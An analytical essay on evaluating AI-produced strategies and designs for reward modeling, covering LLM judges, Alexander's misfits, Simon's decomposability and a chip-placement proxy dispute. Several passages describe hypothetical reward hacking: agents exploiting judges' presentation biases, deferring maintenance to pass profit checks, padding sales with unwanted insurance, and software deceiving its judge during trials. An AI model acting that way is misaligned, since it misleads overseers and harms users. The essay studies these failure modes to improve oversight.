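Questions like these let us train helpers on outcomes before the whole strategy has played out. If a helper gives an event a probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, a standard penalty for the forecast is $(p-o)^2$, which can be calculated without anyone judging whether the forecast sounded convincing. If the event happens, a helper that gave it a 30% chance gets a penalty of 0.49, while one that gave it 80% gets 0.04.

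However, the questions about commissions and rewards can be answered only if the airline makes those cuts. If the judge rejects the plan because of the forecasts, nobody finds out whether they were right. Someone also has to interpret the forecasts together. An airline might survive late planes or angry agents but not both, and the two could easily happen together, since both result from running two kinds of airline at once.

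Objections are less useful against a plan that has no clear flaw but is worse than another plan. In the first row of the table, for example, a critic could object that the airline should use one type of plane, but the judge would be right to reject this because profit would fall from 60 to 50. Objections to the service and the choice of airports fail for the same reason, so the judge would reject every objection that proposes a single change, even though another strategy would earn 20 million more.

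The critic has to propose a complete alternative to win against this plan. The judge then compares the two plans, which is enough for reward modeling and is often easier than judging how good either plan is on its own. For example, a judge who cannot predict the price of fuel may still see that a high price would hurt both plans about equally. But the comparison only shows that a plan is better than the alternatives someone thought of, and it requires a judge who can tell which plan is better.

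### How well people and AI models judge strategies

*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models rank business models the way human experts do. The study used 60 AI-written business models and 60 that people had submitted to a competition. Judges saw two from the same industry and chose the one they thought more likely to succeed. The researchers varied the language model, the prompt and the role the model was told to play, such as founder or investor.

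Single answers were unreliable because models often changed which of two business models they preferred when the order was reversed. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4 Turbo was the most consistent model on the AI-written set, choosing the same business model in both orders in 80.9% of cases, compared with 42.2% for Claude 2 with a basic prompt. On the competition entries, one version of GPT-3.5 was consistent in only 29.9% of cases. Random choice would give 50%, so results below that suggest that a model was often choosing by position.

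Combining many AI evaluations helped a great deal. The combined verdicts correlated at about 0.67 with the experts' verdicts in both studies. Most of the benefit came from more evaluations, and using different models, roles and prompts added a little. But the combined verdict picked the experts' favourite in only five of ten industries in one study and four of ten in the other.

These models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In the preliminary draft *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that ratings of strategy texts still shifted with the wording of the prompt, the context, the sampling and the choice of model. The instability was substantial even in simple tasks, and they expect it to compound in more complex ones. A main agent trained on such ratings could learn to exploit whatever presentation the judge rates highly.

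Human experts also disagree. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business specialists write 413 questions resembling decisions from their own careers. Two specialists independently graded each answer from six AI models. They scored it on five general criteria, marked it against a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements written for that question, and ranked it against the other answers. Ignoring ties, the agreement figures imply that two graders ordered a pair of answers the same way about 72% of the time using the checklist and 67% using overall preference. Dividing the judgement therefore made the graders slightly more consistent.

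The specialists also wrote 33 answers, and 92.4% of these met the study's standard, compared with 56.9% for the best AI model. But each answer was written by the person who had written the question and helped set its checklist, so it would naturally cover the right points. The questions had also been rewritten until a weaker AI model did badly on them. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much better people are at this work, and the study cannot show whether the highly rated advice would have succeeded.

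An AI judge in the same study agreed with individual specialists more closely than the specialists agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as a side effect of the AI judge's more extreme scores. That explanation is doubtful because their measure of agreement depends on how the answers are ranked, not on the gaps between scores. An AI judge with fewer random errors than a single person would produce the same pattern.

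People's ratings of a plan may not predict its results. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone followed entrants in a business plan competition in Nigeria. Judges' scores did not correlate with whether a business survived, how many people it employed, or its sales or profits three years later. A few facts about the entrepreneurs, such as age and ability, had some predictive power. Machine learning did not noticeably improve the predictions, and no method predicted much.

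According to a World Bank blog post on the study, this holds among entrants who had already reached the business-plan stage, so the judges may still have been able to spot much weaker proposals. The researchers analysed winners and non-winners separately because the winners received grants, and a direct comparison would have mixed the quality of a plan with the effect of the money. The same problem arises whenever a judge's verdict decides which plans get funded.

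AI models did much better in a test with a shorter horizon. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper, used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The forecasters saw anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which projects would raise the most. Each AI model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers shared the same set of comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. The researchers registered the predictions before the results were known:

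| Forecaster | Correlation with the final ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Gemini was the best of about 20 models, so its result may be partly due to luck, and its lead over the best investor falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But several versions of GPT-5 were close behind, and the strongest models again did well on a second set of 26 projects, though with lower correlations.

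The ranking also depends on what the forecast is for. One project raised over $480,000 while another raised $10, so an investor mainly needs to find the few big successes. The managers' combined ranking was poor overall, but its top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices.

Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. If the person who gives the final verdict in recursive reward modeling is a weaker judge than the AI assistant, their corrections may similarly make the training signal worse. The experiment did not test overall judgement with AI assistance, though, because the investor never saw Gemini's reasons and could not decide when to accept them.

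Success on Kickstarter is also much simpler than success in business. It depends on how the public responds to a proposal over a few weeks, and competitors have little time to react. Csaszar and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their result extends to longer horizons, strategic interaction between rivals, or plans whose success depends on how well the company carries them out.

### Waiting for the results

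An alternative is to reward the main agent for the results of its strategies instead of judging the strategies themselves. For example, an owner could let an agent run a business and reward it according to the accounts, without needing to know why a strategy worked or failed.

The main cost is time. Porter thinks a company should keep a strategic position for a decade or more, so training on complete results would provide feedback about once every ten years. Luck makes this worse. Suppose one strategy succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about

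$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

companies trying each strategy. A reward model could learn from fewer companies per strategy by pooling results from many similar ones. But pooling assumes that similar strategies have similar results, and in Rivkin's model small differences can be very costly.

The agent might not need to practise on ten-year plans. People have completed decade-long projects without first training on dozens of others, and an agent could perhaps learn skills from short ventures and apply them to longer ones. This is a reasonable hope, but only long-term results can show whether the skills carry over.

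Rewarding profit also lets an agent score well without doing what its owner wants, as the boat did when it circled for points. If the owner checks the accounts after three years, an agent can do well by putting off maintenance until the fourth. The owner can forbid this, wait longer before checking, or hire people to inspect how the agent made its money. Such an inspection is also a form of evaluation, and it may need helpers if the company is large.

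Csaszar and colleagues suggest simulated markets in which AI models could cheaply practise predicting the results of strategies. A simulation would supply the payoff function that real judges lack, and the agent could try thousands of strategies in it. The agent would then favour strategies that do well because the simulation is wrong, much as the Atari agent exploited its frozen reward model. People would have to keep comparing the simulation's forecasts with real events, starting with short-term outcomes such as the airline's turnaround times and ticket sales.

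## Engineering and product designs

An engineer can test a kettle by timing how long it takes to boil, weighing it, measuring how hot the handle gets and adding up the cost of the parts. Most of these results are available as soon as the kettle is built, whereas the results of a ten-year strategy take years. The requirements often conflict. For example, thicker walls might keep the outside cooler but make the kettle heavier. These conflicts make the kettle harder to design, but a judge can still measure the temperature and the weight separately.

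### Good fit as the absence of misfits

The architect Christopher Alexander's *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964) gave an early account of why designs are easier to criticise than to create. It describes design as fitting a form to its context, meaning everything that makes demands on the form. In one example, an engineer who wants a perfectly flat metal surface inks a standard flat block and rubs the metal against it. Ink sticks to the high spots, which the engineer grinds away before trying again. The engineer can see only bad fit, and so recognises good fit by the absence of ink marks.

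Alexander thinks people judge houses in much the same way. They find it almost impossible to describe a house that fits its occupants' lives, but they can easily name what is wrong with one that doesn't: rain comes in, the kitchen is hard to clean, or there is nowhere to park. He calls these problems misfits. In his notation, each possible misfit $i$ has a value $m_i$, which is 1 if the misfit occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A design $x$ fits its context if

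$$m_1(x) = m_2(x) = \dots = m_n(x) = 0.$$

This is a separable judgement with a simple rule, and each misfit is a local flaw that someone can point out.

However, the list of possible misfits has no natural end. Alexander gives the example of matching a button, which requires the right weight, stiffness and electric charge as well as the right size, colour and number of holes. People leave charge off the list because they are unlikely to find a button with a dangerous one. Alexander therefore recommends listing the misfits that seem most likely to occur.

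This advice is sensible for choosing among ordinary buttons but riskier for judging a main agent, whose designs may be unlike any people have considered and may have faults nobody thought likely.

### Why designing is harder to divide than judging

Misfits in a design interact. Fixing one can bring back another, so the designer cannot simply fix them one at a time. In Alexander's example, a house is too dark, so the designer adds windows. The rooms are now bright but lack privacy, and making the windows larger could weaken the walls.

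Alexander illustrates this with 100 lights, each of which stands for a possible misfit. A light that is on has a 50% chance of going off in the next second. A light that is off has a 50% chance of coming back on if any light connected to it is on. The design fits once all the lights are off. How long that takes depends on the connections:

| Connections | Average time until all lights are off |
|---|---|
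| None | About 8 seconds |
| Ten separate groups of ten, fully connected within each group | About 50 minutes |
| Every light connected to every other | About $4 \times 10^{22}$ years |

These figures are slightly more exact than Alexander's estimates of 2 seconds, a quarter of an hour and $10^{22}$ years. The judge does the same work in all three cases, because checking whether the design fits takes one look at each of the 100 lights. As in Rivkin's model of strategy, the connections make a good design hard to find without making a finished one harder to check.

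The example assumes that the judge can see every light. In a real building, some misfits appear only after years of use, and others are visible only to the people who live there.

### What Alexander took back

Alexander's book went further and proposed a way to divide the design work itself. Steadman, in *Christopher Alexander and 'Notes on the Synthesis of Form'*, describes a method that used set theory, graph theory and a computer to split a complex system into subsystems. The designer would group misfits that interacted strongly with each other and only weakly with the rest, solve each group separately, and combine the solutions.

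Alexander soon abandoned this method. According to Gabriel (2023), in *Notes on “Notes on the Synthesis of Form”*, he first repudiated it in 1965 in the essay *A City is Not a Tree*, which contrasts two ways of grouping the parts of a city. In a tree, two groups can overlap only if one contains the other. In a semilattice, which he prefers, groups can also overlap partly. A street corner, for instance, can belong to both a school's surroundings and a shopping area. Alexander argues that people find trees easiest to think with, but that a city planned as a tree cuts through the overlapping activities of its inhabitants. Harary and Rockey (1976), in *A city is not a semilattice either*, agreed that this kind of analysis was valuable but disputed some of his arguments and his conclusions.

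The same complaint could apply to a tree of helper agents. If one helper reports on a chip's speed and another on its heat, neither may consider that the chip slows down when it gets hot. But evaluation doesn't need a strict tree, and in the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike also described the helpers as a directed acyclic graph. In such a graph, a report can feed into several later judgements as long as no chain of reports loops back on itself. The heat report could then inform the judgements of speed, durability and safety.

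In a 1971 preface, Alexander rejected "the whole idea of design methods as a subject of study". He thought it absurd to separate the study of designing from doing it, and regretted that readers had made a cult of his procedure. He had also found that designers didn't need the mathematics, because they could find good groupings by thinking about their own experience of buildings. Decades later, Gabriel tried and failed to reproduce the book's computer results, and traced a series of setbacks Alexander had with his programs.

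In the preface, Alexander objects to following a method blindly, which does not refute the account of misfits. He still recommends solving a design in pieces if the forces within each piece interact densely and affect the rest of the world only weakly.

### When parts can be judged almost separately

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) named this condition in *The Architecture of Complexity*, where he calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building that is perfectly insulated from the outside and has good insulation between its rooms. Thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, which all start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same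 throughout the building.

Simon concludes that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and depends on them only in an aggregate way over a long one. For example, once the temperature has evened out within each room, a single thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

Both conclusions are useful for judging designs. A helper who assesses a phone's battery needs to know how much heat the processor gives off in total, but not which circuits produce it. The first conclusion is also a reason to be cautious about short tests. A battery may pass every test on its own and work well in a new phone, but wear out after only a year next to a hot processor.

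Weak interactions can also add up. Suppose a design has ten subsystems, each scored separately, and each pair of subsystems can raise or lower the design's true value by at most 0.1 points. There are 45 pairs, so the sum of the separate scores may be wrong by up to 4.5 points. When comparing two designs, the judge can be sure that the higher-scoring one is better only if it leads by more than 9 points. The effects will often cancel out, but a main agent could learn to produce designs whose unscored interactions all lower the true value if this raises the separate scores.

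Simon also explains why separate judgements help someone search for a solution. In his example, a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Trying combinations at random takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500, because the burglar can set each dial independently. The clicks make the search easier by rewarding partial progress, but they don't change the final evaluation, since anyone can check a full combination by pulling the door. They help only if a click means that the dial is right.

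### A chip layout scored by cheap measures

Google's work on chip layout is a real example of guiding a search with partial measures. In 2021, Mirhoseini and colleagues described a reinforcement learning agent that places a chip's macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays and processor cores. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than human ones in all key respects, including power use, performance and area.

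The agent places the macros one at a time. Another program then places groups of small cells around them and calculates a proxy cost, a cheap estimate of how good the layout is. In the version that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested, the cost is

$$C = W + 0.5D + 0.5G,$$

where $W$ measures the length of the wires, $D$ how densely the parts are packed, and $G$ how congested the wiring is. Lower is better, and the agent's reward is $-C$. This is a separable judgement of exactly the kind that looks suitable for engineering.

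The final chip has to meet other requirements. Signals must arrive before the chip's clock ticks, and power use must be low. To measure these, engineers use commercial software to place every cell and route every wire. Cheng and colleagues did this for 30 layouts that the agent had produced for one processor, then compared the results with the proxy cost. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, it also gives the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order:

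| Final measure | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length after routing | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total timing shortfall | 0.09 | 55% |
| Worst timing shortfall | 0.05 | 53% |

Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, so the proxy predicts power to some extent but barely predicts timing. If the measures follow bell curves, choosing the layout with the lowest proxy cost out of 30 would on average improve power use by about one standard deviation over the average layout, but timing by only 0.3. Choosing directly by power or timing would improve that measure by about two standard deviations.

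All 30 layouts already had a low proxy cost, so the correlations might be higher in a sample that included terrible layouts. If so, the proxy could be useful early in training and stop being useful later. That would help little, because reinforcement learning keeps lowering the proxy cost long after it stops producing terrible layouts.

Cheng and colleagues also compared different layout methods. These are their results for a four-core processor called BlackParrot, using an older 45-nanometre technology:

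| Layout method | Proxy cost | Total timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Power (milliwatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 3,013 | 4,512 |
| Google's agent, pre-trained | 0.970 | 1,487 | 4,569 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 356 | 4,429 |
| Google's agent, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 1,203 | 4,822 |
| RePlAce, an academic tool | 1.151 | 868 | 4,485 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 322 | 4,470 |

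Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and keeps them more selectively over time, had the best proxy cost and the worst timing, while the reverse was true of the human expert. This is an extreme case, but the layout with the lowest proxy cost did not have the smallest total timing shortfall in any of the nine combinations of processor and technology.

Some of the mismatch may be noise. When Cheng and colleagues trained Google's agent nine times on the same processor, the proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, while the total timing shortfall ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. If tiny differences in a layout can change the routed result this much, even a far better proxy might predict timing poorly.

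### Where the chip dispute stands

The dispute over Google's method extends beyond its proxy. According to Cheng and colleagues, Google researchers objected in 2024 that the group's earlier tests had used no pre-training, too little computing power and outdated chip technologies, and that some of the training runs might not have finished. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the tests with the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, doubled the suggested number of training rounds and added 7-nanometre designs.

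In the updated results, as of November 2025, simulated annealing had a lower proxy cost than Google's pre-trained agent in six of nine cases and shorter wires in seven. The agent had better timing in six. For BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre technology, the agent used about 21,500 processor-hours and simulated annealing about 900, counting each graphics chip as ten ordinary processors. On the larger designs, Cheng and colleagues judged that human experts did better than the agent on the final measures in five of six cases.

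Cheng and colleagues conclude that the older methods are still better. Their own finding about the proxy weakens part of that case, since beating the agent on proxy cost is weak evidence that the finished chip will meet its timing. The comparison with human experts is stronger because it uses the final measures. Cheng and colleagues are also a party to the dispute, and they ran the agent on fewer machines than Google did, although they argue that this affected only its speed. They write that Google had still not released all the data and code behind the original paper, and that the paper's claims about pre-training and large designs remain unconfirmed.

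*Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is more favourable to approximate rewards, reporting that shortcuts such as grouping the small cells and ignoring the exact position of each connection save a lot of time without significantly harming the feedback. That result concerns how accurately the program estimates quantities like wire length, and even an accurate estimate of wire length can be a poor guide to timing.

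The chip case is therefore weak evidence against dividing an evaluation. After routing, software can measure timing, power and area separately, and can identify which signals arrive late. The problem came from replacing these measures with faster ones. A chip designer who knows that timing matters can still end up with a reward that barely reflects it, because measuring timing for every attempt would take too long. One remedy is to use the fast measures to discard obviously bad layouts, route a sample of the rest, and keep retraining a reward model to predict the routed results.

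### Designs that people have to use

Software can measure whether a signal arrives late more directly than whether people will understand a product. Suppose the main agent designs an app for buying train tickets. Helpers can check how quickly each screen loads, whether the text is large enough, and how many taps a purchase takes. The app may pass all these checks and still confuse people because "flexible" means a refundable ticket on one screen and a choice of trains on another.

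A critic could point out this inconsistency, and a person could confirm it by looking at the two screens. Other problems depend on the user. An expert who has worked on ticketing for years may find the fare names obvious and be unable to imagine how a tourist reads them. Helpers trained to satisfy that expert would learn to miss the same problem.

Much of the quality of a software architecture, the way a program is divided into parts, shows only when someone changes the program. In a near-decomposable program, a programmer can replace the payment system without changing the timetable. Helpers can count the links between parts, but the count is another proxy, because a few links in the wrong place can cause more trouble than many harmless ones. A more direct test is to have helpers make ten changes the owner might want, then see how much code each one alters and what breaks. The owner has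 to guess which changes will matter, much as Alexander's designer has to guess which misfits are likely.

Taste is a different case. Alexander describes Slovakian peasants who were famous for their beautiful shawls until they got access to factory-made dyes in the early twentieth century. The dyes were just as brilliant and came in more colours, but the shawls became crude. He thinks the weavers could only recognise a bad shawl when they saw one, and that over generations they had stopped repeating their mistakes. If they had been gifted designers, he argues, the decline would be hard to explain.

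On this account, the weavers were judges more than designers, and they didn't need a list of criteria. Ordinary reward modeling would be enough for shawls, because a person can take in a whole shawl at a glance.

A large building is harder to evaluate, because nobody can take it in all at once from the drawings. Alexander's later aims show that its quality can depend on much more than removing a list of misfits. Gabriel quotes him as wanting a building to carry his "eternal sadness" and come close to the point of tears. Helpers could check the drainage and daylight and prepare a virtual tour, but whoever judges the building by this standard has to experience something like the finished place.

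### Trying the design out

With a prototype, the judge can observe how the parts work together instead of predicting it. Alexander calls putting a prototype in its real context "the real criterion of fit". For example, a judge who didn't foresee that the fare names would confuse tourists can see some of them buy the wrong ticket.

Larger trials reveal more. If a fault affects 10% of users, a trial with five people has a 41% chance of showing it, and a trial with 20 people has an 88% chance. If the fault affects 1% of users, a trial with 20 people has only an 18% chance of showing it, and reaching 95% takes about 300 people. Comparing two good designs takes far more people. Researchers would need about 6,000 users per app to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an app that lets 82% of users finish a purchase and one that lets 80% do so, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

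A main agent might produce thousands of designs during training. People could try out only a small fraction of them, so a reward model would have to predict the trial results for the rest.

Someone also has to decide what to observe. If the trial measures only sales, the agent may add travel insurance to every order and make it hard to remove. Watching people use the app and asking them afterwards what they thought they had bought would reveal this, but would take more work than counting sales.

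Alexander's examples from traditional building suggest that learning from use works best when builders live with a design's faults and can soon fix them. Someone living in an igloo notices dripping snow and cuts a hole to let in cold air. On winter hunts, the Eskimo builders he describes make a new igloo every night, so a mistake does little harm. An app is similar in some ways, since its owner can watch people use it today and change it tomorrow.

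Engineers cannot test a bridge's strength by letting the public drive over it until it collapses, and a fault such as corrosion may take decades to appear. Rare failures are hard to measure even when each trial is quick. To be 95% confident that a medical device fails less than once in 10,000 uses, its makers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Software designed to deceive its judge could behave well throughout a trial and cause harm only after release.

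Engineers can often test a bridge design in stages. They might start with a computer model, then load a single beam until it breaks, and then measure how the finished bridge bends under a few heavy lorries before opening it. Helpers could run the model and look for loads that the engineers had not considered. The engineers would then have to judge whether the model represents wind, rust and traffic well enough for its results to apply to the real bridge.
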